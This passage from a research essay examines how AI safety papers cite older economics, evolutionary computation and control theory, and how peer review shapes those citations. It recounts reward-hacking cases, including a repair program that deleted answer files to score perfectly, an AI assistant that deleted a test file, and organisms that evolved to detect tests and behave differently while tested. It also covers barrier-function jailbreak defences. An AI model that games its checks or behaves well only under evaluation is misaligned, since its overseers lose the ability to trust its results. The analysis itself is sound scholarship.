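With the larger bonus, test results rise by 34% while the total falls by 11%, so a school that looked only at test results would think the bonus had worked.

A bonus might also persuade the teacher to work longer, but in this example the teacher would have to work 12.5 hours instead of 10 under the larger bonus to bring the total back to 4.47. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better by offering a weaker incentive than it could, or a fixed salary. An employer couldn't work out when to do that from Goodhart's law or Kerr's cases.

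### What the economics of contracts offers AI

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) introduced this result to AI researchers. It is a *bridging survey*, a paper written to introduce one field's literature to another. Of its 80 references, 45 were at least ten years old. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield works on law and economics.

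Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that contracts almost never cover everything. People can't foresee every situation, writing more clauses costs money, and a court can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. They match each of these reasons to a reason why designers give AI systems faulty rewards. They conclude that such faults are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so researchers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of a perfect one.

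AI safety research has taken from the economists Holmström and Milgrom the advice to weaken some rewards on purpose. For example, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for letting other drivers in. A strong reward for speed may make the car drive inconsiderately, so a weaker one could produce better driving overall.

They also use a result on property rights from Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. When a contract can't cover everything, it can be best to give ownership to whoever makes the decisions that matter most. In the extreme case, the owner sells the firm to the manager, who then bears all the consequences. For an AI system that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that reflects advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as the accuracy of the tags.

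Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow three more ideas, which they call more speculative, for future systems that might resist changes to their goals. One comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants, who can signal ability through education because abler people find it easier. A well-aligned system should similarly lose less from human correction, so its willingness to ask for help might signal alignment. They point out that a system could fake this signal by asking only about things that matter little to its goals.

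Some of the economics fits AI less well. Economists explain some gaps in contracts as bargaining tactics, but designers don't bargain with machines as employers do with employees. Employees also have aims of their own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this second difference is smaller than it looks, because a system with a faulty reward in effect pursues a different aim from its designer's.

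The largest difference between contracts and reward functions is in what fills their gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path. A person whose contract didn't mention the vase would still walk around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. It is hard to punish a robot through the courts or its reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count it as a penalty. This is a research programme for which economics has no ready-made method.

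### Creatures that fell over and programs that deleted the answers

The second survey comes from evolutionary computation. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories of experiments that had surprised them. They received 90 and published 32, with the people involved as co-authors. In many of the stories, the surprise came from the *fitness function*, the score that determines which candidates reproduce.

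Karl Sims published two papers in 1994 on simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to evolve ways of walking, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The winning creatures were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

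Peter Krčah ran into a similar problem in 2008 while breeding simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the height of their centre of gravity, and some grew into motionless towers. He then scored how high a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some became long poles with a heavy top, which tipped over and swung their feet into the air, scoring almost ten times higher than before.

The other case is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Westley Weimer described this in 2013. In an experiment that Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Weimer published in 2010, the score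 depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in text files. One candidate program deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

The second GenProg case closely resembles what coding systems do now. *ImpossibleBench* opens with a developer's 2025 complaint that an AI assistant had "just casually deleted my test file".

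According to Lehman and colleagues, most stories like these had never been published. Researchers treated the incidents as bugs, fixed them and joked about them at conferences. Safety researchers can't fairly be blamed for not citing unpublished stories, although they could have found Sims's and Weimer's papers. The survey is mainly for digital evolution researchers and biologists, and it discusses AI safety in only one paragraph near the end. Joel Lehman followed it in 2019 with a paper on evolutionary computation and AI safety.

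### Which older works the papers cite

The table shows whether four papers cite the three economic works or any experiments from evolutionary computation. Two of the papers are the surveys. The other two, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), offer mathematical theories of reward hacking.

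| Paper | Goodhart | Kerr | Holmström and Milgrom | Evolutionary computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018 | – | – | Used | – |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Token | – | – | Used |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021 | – | Token | – | – |
| Wang and Huang, 2026 | – | – | Used | – |

Each of the four papers cites at most one of the three economic works. Two of the three papers that don't cite Goodhart still depend on economics, so checking only for Goodhart would wrongly suggest that none of the three draws on it.

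Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which a website's owner cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Space and attention are limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each score at 5. A system that maximizes only the first two scores raises them to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero. The sum of those two rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

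They prove more generally that if each attribute has diminishing returns, and the attributes left out of the objective can fall far enough, then optimizing *any* fixed incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount. They propose either preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes or repeatedly revising its objective.

This is close to the teacher's problem, but the paper doesn't cite Holmström and Milgrom. Hadfield-Menell had explained their result in the 2018 survey, so he certainly knew it. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that an author hasn't read a work. The paper does cite a condensed version of the survey, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), which keeps the result but omits the teacher example. The paper also cites Kerr for the claim that small changes to people's incentives often backfire. It calls learning people's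 preferences an old problem in economics, but cites a statistics article, Bradley and Terry (1952), as the source.

Wang and Huang build directly on the 1991 model, and six of their 21 references are to economics at least ten years old. In their version, an AI system divides limited effort among many qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Each quality has a *distortion index*, which is the weight the system gives it divided by the weight it deserves. In the last row of the teacher table, the index could be 1.5 for tests and 0.5 for creative thinking if the bonus and the teacher's own values each supplied half of the motivation. Employers can rarely calculate such numbers for a person, but developers can inspect the model that assigns the rewards, so Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before release.

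They correctly prove that unmeasured qualities get too little effort, but their rule that a measured quality with an index above 1 always gets too much is wrong. Suppose the school also measures attendance, values it as much as each of the other two qualities, and rewards it so heavily that its index is 3. The teacher would then spend about 78% of the time on attendance, 20% on tests and 2% on creative thinking. Tests would get less than the ideal third, even though their index is still 1.5.

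Wang and Huang present applying Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI alignment as a contribution of their paper. They don't cite the 2018 survey, which had already proposed treating faulty rewards as a problem of this kind, or the 2021 paper. This is the reverse of the usual complaint that safety papers overlook older work from other fields.

### Theorems, slogans and anecdotes

Economics appears in other recent papers in two quite different forms. The examples came from a search for recent work on reward hacking, and all but one date from 2025 or 2026. They are not a random sample, and the discussion below covers how they introduce the idea, not their full reference lists.

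Theoretical papers tend to use economists' models. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies what a designer can gain by combining the outputs of several AI models. It cites Holmström and Milgrom on how effort on one task can make another harder or easier, and compares this with how its own model links different qualities of an output.

More applied papers tend to use Goodhart's law as a slogan: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which examines whether AI systems learn to exploit loopholes in regulations, cites a 1984 reprint of Goodhart's paper for the slogan. The wording actually comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was drawing on the chapter by Keith Hoskin that Casper and colleagues cite. Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward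 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states the law in its opening discussion without citing a source.

Machine learning now also has its own literature on Goodhart's law. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on the law and value alignment and another on the law in reinforcement learning. Some of this newer work is closer to Goodhart's original point than the slogan is. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a measure that tracks the true goal under ordinary behaviour. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. A system that maximizes average speed is hacking the reward if it makes commutes worse than ordinary human driving does.

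Using only the slogan leaves out earlier analysis and advice. Wang and colleagues propose that reward hacking follows from reducing complicated human aims to a simple score and then optimizing hard, so it isn't just a bug. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments, calling it a "structural consequence" of optimizing imperfect objectives. The experiments are new evidence, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had made the general point eight years earlier and included Holmström and Milgrom's advice on what to do about it. The omission may matter little in practice, because RLHF's usual penalty on drift already weakens the influence of the measured reward.

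These papers draw on evolutionary computation mostly for anecdotes, often second-hand. For older cases, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* cites Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 DeepMind post, whose accompanying list includes evolved creatures and programs. The list is a sensible source and names the origin of each example, but a paper that cites nothing else leaves the original researchers out of its references.

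Researchers in evolutionary computation offered methods as well as anecdotes. In 1999 Marc Schoenauer and colleagues published "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". They had used a standard geological criterion to score guesses about the layout of underground rock, and the evolutionary algorithm produced high-scoring layouts that an expert dismissed as absurd. As the title suggests, running an optimizer against a score can reveal what is wrong with the score. Robert Feldt drew a similar lesson from a simulated aircraft brake that got a perfect score by making the force calculation overflow, and his work helped to start a branch of software testing.

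Another of Lehman and colleagues' stories is relevant to AI systems that behave well only while someone is testing them. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves in response. Ofria made the test inputs match normal conditions, but some organisms then varied their behaviour at random, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The published account takes two paragraphs and gives no data, so a safety researcher could cite it as a precedent but would have to develop the method almost from scratch.

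## Control theory in AI safety papers

Control theory studies how to keep a changing system behaving as intended by adjusting its inputs. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the driver's setting and opens or closes the throttle. Engineers call the car the *plant* and the device that adjusts it the *controller*. Much of the theory consists of proofs that a controller will work despite disturbances, such as hills, or small errors in the engineer's model of the plant.

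*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited five control works in 2016, and the 2023 survey of RLHF cited none. Since 2025, however, several papers have applied control methods directly to language models.

### How a barrier function works

A barrier function is a tool for keeping a system within a set of safe states. The engineer chooses a function *h* that is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe and negative when it isn't. The controller must then make sure that

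*dh/dt* ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

where *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. In other words, *h* may fall, but never faster than *α* times its current value.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall. If *x* is its distance from the wall in metres, we can use *h* = *x* − 2. With *α* = 0.5 per second, the rule sets these limits:

| Distance from wall | *h* | What the rule requires |
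|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 | Approach at no more than 4 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 | Approach at no more than 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 | Approach at no more than 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | Don't approach |
| 1 m | −1 | Back away at 0.5 m/s or more |

A robot that starts at 10 metres and always approaches as fast as the rule allows will have about 1.1 metres of margin left after four seconds, and the margin will never reach zero.

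A separate *safety filter* can check each command from the robot's main controller and make the smallest change that satisfies the rule, so the main controller doesn't have to account for the wall. The filter would leave a command to approach at 1.5 m/s unchanged at 6 metres, but would cut it to 0.5 m/s at 3 metres.

The guarantee depends on the filter checking continuously. If it checked only every three seconds, the robot could set off from 10 metres at the permitted 4 m/s and hit the wall before the next check. This matters for language models, which produce text in separate steps.

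### Perrier's complaint

In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier says that much of this research only reports observations about particular models and "lacks formalisation common in control literature", which makes results hard to compare or generalize.

Perrier writes that control theory is "often implicit or absent" from alignment methods. As evidence, Perrier sorts these methods into six groups, such as learning from preferences and testing for dangerous behaviour, and then lists six weaknesses that control theory might help with. The claim may well be true, but Perrier doesn't count how many papers use or cite control theory, so a later study would have no figure to compare with its own.

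At least one of Perrier's examples is wrong. Perrier cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) as an example of "empirical evaluations of safety protocols" that lack formal proofs, but its main argument is that empirical tests are not enough and that AI systems need formal guarantees.

Perrier also gives a toy example of what control theory could add. It treats a model's safety score as a weighted sum of the model's parameters plus noise, and derives a controller that adjusts the parameters during training. For a real language model, nobody knows the weights in such a sum or has reason to think that a weighted sum would predict the score well. The printed formula also pushes every parameter towards zero, regardless of the designer's target.

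Perrier discusses the objection that language models are too large and irregular for this kind of mathematics, and replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. This is reasonable, but the toy example can't show whether the bounds would be tight enough to be useful, which has to be tested empirically.

Perrier's own reference list has 59 entries, 11 of which are control works from before 2015, all of them textbooks. They include Donald Kirk's *Optimal Control Theory* (1970) and *Robust and Optimal Control* (1996) by Kemin Zhou, John Doyle and Keith Glover. Much of the mathematics in the appendix comes from another, by Leonard Berkovitz and Negash Medhin. Most of the others are cited only in a list of types of control that might be useful. None of the 59 entries is a paper on barrier functions.

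### A plan for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that Perrier miscites, proposes building AI systems with three extra parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will satisfy that statement or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

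The proposal resembles what control engineers do for aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues write that stating safety requirements formally is routine in the design of automatic controllers, and cite Paulo Tabuada's 2009 textbook on verifying and controlling hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. They cite the book again for earlier work on verifying controllers. Both are background citations, and the paper doesn't apply a barrier function or any other control method.

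It draws more on formal software verification, a neighbouring field in computer science. *Alignment Gaps* accused interpretability papers of overlooking this research, but some safety researchers clearly know it. Several of the 17 authors, including Sanjit Seshia and Alessandro Abate, had worked on verification for years.

### Language models as plants

Some researchers have treated a language model itself as the plant. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied a barrier function to the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). They recorded hidden states from safe and harmful answers and trained small neural networks to give safe states positive scores and unsafe states negative ones. These scores serve as *h*. While the model is writing, the method checks the score at each token and, if the barrier rule fails,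 makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the rule.

The method was tested on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On Ministral-8B, the average share of attacks that produced harmful answers fell from 51% to 0.8% across nine types of attack. A tenth type, which adapts to the defence, still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 74%. On Gemma-2-9B, the adaptive attack's success rate fell only from 70% to 53%, and results varied widely between runs.

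Tran and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities, but the smallest one, Qwen2-1.5B, fell from 25% to 13% accuracy on school mathematics problems. Most of the other steering methods they tried caused a similar drop.

The constant *α* controls how strongly the method corrects unsafe states. In the robot example, a larger *α* would make the robot back away from the wall faster. Raising *α* from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but it also increased the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 77% in a test of excessive caution.

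The barrier rule seems to strengthen the defence beyond what the scores achieve alone. The defence was much weaker when the researchers used the same scores only to decide when to apply a fixed correction. This is therefore a substantive use of control theory.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for the language model than for the robot. The robot can measure its distance from the wall, but the language model has only a learned score, so harmful text that scores as safe will get through. The training labels are also crude, because every token in a harmful answer counts as unsafe, even a polite opening. The proof also assumes that a simple approximation describes how the hidden state changes from one token to the next.

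*Reachability analysis* is a second control method that researchers have applied to language models. It finds the states from which a system will fail whatever the controller does. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid a crash.

To find such states, the method gives each one a value

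*V*(*s*) = min( *h*(*s*), max *V*(*s*′) )

where *h*(*s*) is the current safety margin and the maximum is over the states *s*′ that the controller could move to next. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the idea to hidden states, treating harmful answers as the failures. The aim is to detect that a model is heading for a harmful answer before it has written one.

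### Old textbooks and a recent tool

The table shows the control works from before 2015 that three of these papers cite, and whether the papers apply a control method.

| Paper | Pre-2015 control works cited | Control method applied |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Tabuada's 2009 textbook; a 2010 paper on inverse optimal control; a 1996 robotics paper on uncertainty in sensing and control | None |
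| Perrier, 2025 | 11 textbooks | Toy example only |
| Tran and colleagues, 2026 | Hassan Khalil's *Nonlinear Systems* (2002 edition) | Barrier functions, on four language models |

Tran and colleagues' paper makes the most use of control theory but cites the fewest older works on it. It takes barrier functions mainly from a 2017 article by Aaron Ames, Xiangru Xu, Jessy Grizzle and Tabuada, and from later extensions. In 2026 that article was nine years old, one year short of the ten-year threshold for an older reference. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which uses a related technique, cites a 2016 conference paper on barrier functions that just meets the threshold.

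The criticism that safety researchers ignore old work is weak for barrier functions, because the tool took its present form only in the 2010s. A researcher writing in 2016, for example, could not have cited the 2017 article.

As with social choice, specialists in the field seem to have brought its methods into AI safety themselves. Tabuada co-wrote a 2025 paper on using barrier functions to control text generation. Wei Xiao, who co-wrote *BarrierSteer*, had co-written a 2021 extension of the 2017 article, and Somil Bansal had co-written a 2017 overview of reachability. Their papers show that control theory is entering the safety literature, but not that other safety researchers have started reading it.

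Tabuada also co-wrote *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), a survey that explains neural networks to control engineers. It describes RLHF as feedback control, with the language model as the plant and the reward model supplying the feedback. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues say that several alignment efforts take this view "even if this is not explicitly stated". The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show that the people who developed RLHF took anything from control theory. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also say that researchers have so far used only fairly simple control techniques to improve neural networks and their training.

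### What a search for "control" finds

In AI safety, "control" can mean keeping human authority over AI systems or containing a model that works against its operators, and neither meaning requires control theory. Perrier's paper uses the word in both senses. Its ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack" runs from error correction in computer memory to government policy, a range so broad that almost any safety measure counts as control.

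In three reference lists, a hand count of titles containing "control" or a word derived from it shows how inaccurate a keyword search for control theory would be.

| Paper | Titles with "control" | Control theory or engineering | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Perrier | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Tran and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Eight of the 33 matches are false, including Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and a paper on "controlled text generation", a term from language processing. The matches come from three papers that all discuss control theory, so the share of false matches would probably be much higher in ordinary safety papers.

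The search also misses works on control theory that don't have "control" in their titles, such as Khalil's textbook. Searching by author can turn up citations that aren't about control theory. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 1950 book by Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of feedback, but only in a list of people who warned about advanced AI.

More specific terms such as "barrier function" and "Lyapunov" would give fewer false matches. "Reachability" is less reliable, because computer scientists also use it when verifying software.

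### Control methods from robotics and reinforcement learning

Many control ideas reach AI safety through *safe reinforcement learning*, which trains systems by trial and error while limiting the harm they can do. One well-known method, constrained policy optimization (2017), maximizes reward while keeping an average measure of harm below a limit. Another, shielding (2018), blocks actions that would break a formal rule. Both appeared at AI conferences, so a database could reasonably classify them as computer science.

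Reachability analysis traditionally computes *V* by dividing the possible states into a grid. With 100 points for each dimension, a system with two dimensions needs 10,000 values and one with six needs a trillion. In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate the values, which made it possible to analyze much larger systems.

Robotics researchers have built on this work. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that changes a robot's planned action only when that action would be unsafe. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) cites a 2017 overview when introducing reachability and the 2019 paper for the approximation. Both sources are recent, although researchers had published the main equations by 2005.

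Other robotics papers cite both control theory and work on language-model safety. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025), which covers robots that run on large AI models, cites the 2017 barrier article, a 2013 article on the mathematics of reachability, and work on protecting language models from malicious prompts. It might not count as an AI safety paper if the study's definition excludes papers about a single application.

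*BarrierSteer* cites 11 works that develop or apply barrier functions. Five appeared in control journals or at a control conference, three in robotics venues and two at a machine learning conference, and one is a preprint. A database that sorted papers by venue would therefore count fewer than half of them as control engineering.

Labels can also err in the other direction. Li and colleagues report that engineering makes up 20% of the literature cited in general AI and machine learning, and this share is probably an example of that error. The two errors could partly cancel out, so the total could be plausible even if individual labels were wrong.

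## Whether reviewers, surveys and new venues change what authors cite

Control methods reached AI safety mostly because control engineers wrote safety papers. Safety researchers might also learn about older work from a reviewer, a bridging survey or a workshop. Some evidence exists on each route, but most of it concerns machine learning in general, and very little shows that anyone changed what they cite.

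### Citing without reading

Academic papers usually have a related work section, which describes earlier research and explains how the new work differs. In 2022 a safety researcher began urging people who post research on LessWrong to write such sections too, hoping it would make them read the literature. Many of them seemed to be redoing academic work or could have benefited from it. One of the researcher's examples, however, John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions", referred to physics and statistics but left out similar research in machine learning.

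By April 2026 the same researcher had reviewed for machine learning conferences for about four years and had lost much of this hope. Many related work sections seemed to misrepresent the papers they cited or to rely only on their abstracts. Authors learned some names but rarely searched systematically, and language models now let them write the section with even less reading. In the researcher's view, junior people often know that the literature matters but haven't learned how to read a paper quickly or check their understanding of it. If so, teaching those skills or writing literature reviews for others would do more good than demanding another section.

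Yong, a commenter on LessWrong, similarly complains that many papers cite work without engaging with it, and that some mischaracterize it, especially when inexperienced researchers leave the writing to a language model. Yong has looked up cited papers and found that their results were nearly identical to the citing paper's, or the opposite. In their own papers, Yong tries to name the closest earlier work and state what it found, which is hard to do without reading it.

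These are two people's impressions, and reviewers see many weak submissions that never get published. But the problem is well documented elsewhere. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how authors often cited a short letter from 1980 as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. The letter had reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that it covered only hospital patients. Fang and colleagues also mention an estimate that 80% of authors hadn't read the full text of papers they cited.

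Critics can still have some effect on what authors cite. One LessWrong author described writing a prior work section with a particular critic's complaints in mind. Another reader then objected that the post cited too little, having counted only two papers in its literature review. The post cited 14, but some were in footnotes and the formatting was ambiguous.

### What reviewers asked of safety papers

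NeurIPS publishes reviews of the papers it accepts. In two of the 14 reviews of four safety papers from 2016 to 2020, the reviewer asked for prior work from economics. These reviews can't show how often reviewers do this, because the sample is tiny and the papers were picked by name. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who already knew the economics of contracts well, co-wrote two of the four papers.

The clearest request came from the second reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of incomplete objectives. The reviewer complained that the paper introduced its own model of a human without connecting it to discrete choice or quantal response models. Discrete choice models, such as the simple Bradley–Terry model, describe how people pick one option from several. Quantal response models, from game theory, assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes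 make mistakes, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The reviewer also said the paper would need to cite computer scientist Craig Boutilier's work on learning people's preferences by asking them questions.

The published paper follows this advice only in part. Its paragraph on interaction between humans and AI calls preference elicitation "an old problem in economics" and lists several ways to learn what people want. Another reviewer had asked for that paragraph to include research on reward learning, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell probably expanded it in response to the reviews. But the section that describes the model of the human still mentions neither discrete choice nor quantal response.

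The four reviewers disagreed about the paper's use of prior work. One knew of no analogous research, another thought the coverage "could have been significantly better", a third found it broad but wanted to know how the paper differed from earlier work, and the fourth was satisfied. None mentioned Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, probably the closest older work that the paper leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had little to gain with reviewers by reading more economics. One reviewer raised their paper's score because the authors had promised to simplify the mathematics, and another raised it because they had offered to relate the paper to nearer-term problems. The summary that accompanied the decision lists three concerns, none of them about missing literature.

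The other request to cite economics was vaguer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) argues that nobody can work out what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how they make decisions. One reviewer knew of "some work in economics about rationality of agents" that might be worth citing, but didn't name any, so almost any economics reference would have satisfied the request.

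Another reviewer of the same paper was much more precise about recent safety research. This reviewer said that Everitt and colleagues had already proved a theorem the paper claimed to introduce, as Theorem 11 of their 2017 paper. The authors replied that the earlier paper was about something else, but the reviewer disagreed and advised them to put less emphasis on the theorem. Review can catch a rediscovery when the reviewer has read the earlier paper, and an alignment researcher is more likely to have read a safety paper from the previous year than an article in *Social Choice and Welfare*.

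Reviewers sometimes raise ideas from other fields without asking for a citation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a person and a robot who both try to maximize the person's reward, although only the person knows what it is. One reviewer pointed out that Nash equilibrium comes from the theory of non-cooperative games and might be the wrong term for players who cooperate. A second reviewer wanted the authors to justify using it, because a game can have several equilibria. Neither asked for a reference, and the second called the discussion of prior work "very comprehensive". That praise has some basis, since the paper cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article on misplaced rewards and links its model to the principal–agent problem.

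Reviewers were less enthusiastic about Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones. Another was reluctant to accept the paper because it was too similar to earlier work on learning from preferences, and gave a 2016 paper as an example. None of the three reviewers asked for citations to older work in statistics.

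The method later became the basis of RLHF, so its similarity to earlier work was a poor guide to its value. Reviews like these may also discourage authors from explaining how much they owe to older research. Writing that a method is essentially a 1952 statistical model with a neural network attached helps the reader, but also gives a reviewer grounds to call the paper incremental. The five sets of reviewers' comments available here, including one remark that *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) discusses the relevant literature, can't show how often this happens.

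### How often reviewers name missing papers

A much larger dataset covers machine learning as a whole. Long, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers*, collected 76,143 reviews of 21,598 papers from two conferences and extracted the works that reviewers recommended.

| Conference | Papers | Papers with a recommended work | Reviews | Reviews recommending a work |
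|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2017–2022 | 12,072 | 42% | 41,530 | 14% |
| NeurIPS, 2013–2021 | 9,526 | 25% | 34,613 | 9% |
| Both | 21,598 | 35% | 76,143 | 12% |

The ICLR figures include rejected papers, but the NeurIPS figures cover only accepted papers. This difference may explain much of the gap, since rejected papers probably have more omissions.

Reviewers mostly recommended papers from leading AI conferences, most often NeurIPS and ICLR. More than 60% of the recommended works had come out in the three years before the submission, compared with at most 40% of the works the authors had already cited. Reviewers at these conferences therefore tend to shift reference lists slightly toward newer work.

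Recommendations change any one paper's reference list only slightly. Papers that received any got about 2.5 on average. Suppose a paper has 40 references, 16 of them recent, and its authors add all 2.5 recommended works, of which 1.5 are recent. The recent share rises from 40% to about 41%. Even if every recommendation were an old economics article, so few additions could not make a list of machine learning papers broad. They could still matter a great deal to the paper's argument if one of them had already proved its theorem.

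Long and colleagues counted a work as missing only if the reviewer gave a formal reference or a link. This rule would miss the requests for "discrete choice models" and "some work in economics". A reviewer can link to a recent paper in their own subfield but will probably describe a half-remembered literature from another discipline in words, so the dataset may especially understate requests for older outside work. It may also count as missing some works that the authors had already cited, because Long and colleagues assumed that a formal reference in a review meant an omission.

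Other datasets of reviews are even less suited to this question. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) includes a 1 to 5 score for "meaningful comparison", but a paper can get the lowest score either for showing little awareness of related work or for lacking a necessary experiment. *COMPARE* (2021) sorts reviewers' remarks about comparisons into those about datasets, rival methods, tasks and measures of performance, and has no category for complaints that a paper overlooks older work in economics.

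Even reviewers who study citations professionally seldom point out missing references. *Implicit reporting standards in bibliometric research* (2025) classified roughly 1,100 comments from reviews of papers on the measurement of research. Only 11 (1.0%) were about missing references, while 9.6% asked for more detail about methods. This doesn't contradict the 35% figure, which is a share of papers rather than comments. If each paper drew 30 comments, and each comment had a 1% chance of naming a missing reference, about a quarter of papers would receive at least one.

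### What conferences ask reviewers to check

Reviewers may have little reason to search outside their field. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers, half from AI and half from human–computer interaction, and surveyed another 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewees considered checking citations a low priority and checked only some.

The same study examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six venues in those two fields. Five asked reviewers to consider how a paper relates to existing research, but none explained how to judge whether a citation supports the claim attached to it. Only ICLR encouraged reviewers to look up related work.

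ICML tells reviewers who notice a missing work to consider whether including it would change the paper's conclusions, and adds that some omissions are minor and easy to fix. This is sensible advice for a reviewer with several papers to read, and many of the omissions that critics complain about would count as minor under it. For example, citing the argumentation literature would not have changed the theorem in the 2018 debate paper. The rule works less well when an older article already contains a paper's main result, because citing that article would show that the result isn't new without changing the conclusion.

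Checking citations is also becoming more work. Fang and colleagues report that papers at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, cited an average of about 15 works in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 80 citations would need nearly seven hours, and would still not have looked for work the paper left out.

### Do surveys lead readers to the originals?

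A bridging survey can reach people whom no reviewer would. It could increase citations to older work if its readers cite the originals, or replace those citations if they cite only the survey.

Several of the papers on social choice and alignment covered earlier cite both the 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues and older works such as Arrow's. But social choice theorists wrote some of them and would have cited Arrow anyway. A better test would use papers by people who had never cited social choice research before they cited Conitzer and colleagues.

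The evidence from the economics of contracts is mixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the survey that connected contracts to AI alignment and three works on why contracts have gaps, one each on mistakes, enforcement problems and drafting costs. The survey gives much the same reasons, so it may have led them to these works. But Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the survey, so this isn't evidence of how it affects an ordinary reader. Wang and Huang used Holmström and Milgrom's model without citing the survey, so at least some authors find the original works another way.

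Readers who read only the survey also pick up its mistakes. Fang and colleagues describe a well-known case from human–computer interaction. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the concept of affordances, roughly the actions that an object makes possible. Donald Norman brought it into design, arguably with a different meaning, and later published a correction, but other authors kept repeating the misinterpretation. Judged by citation counts, the field would seem to have adopted an older outside idea successfully, but many of the people using the idea had never checked the source.

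### The ILIAD proceedings

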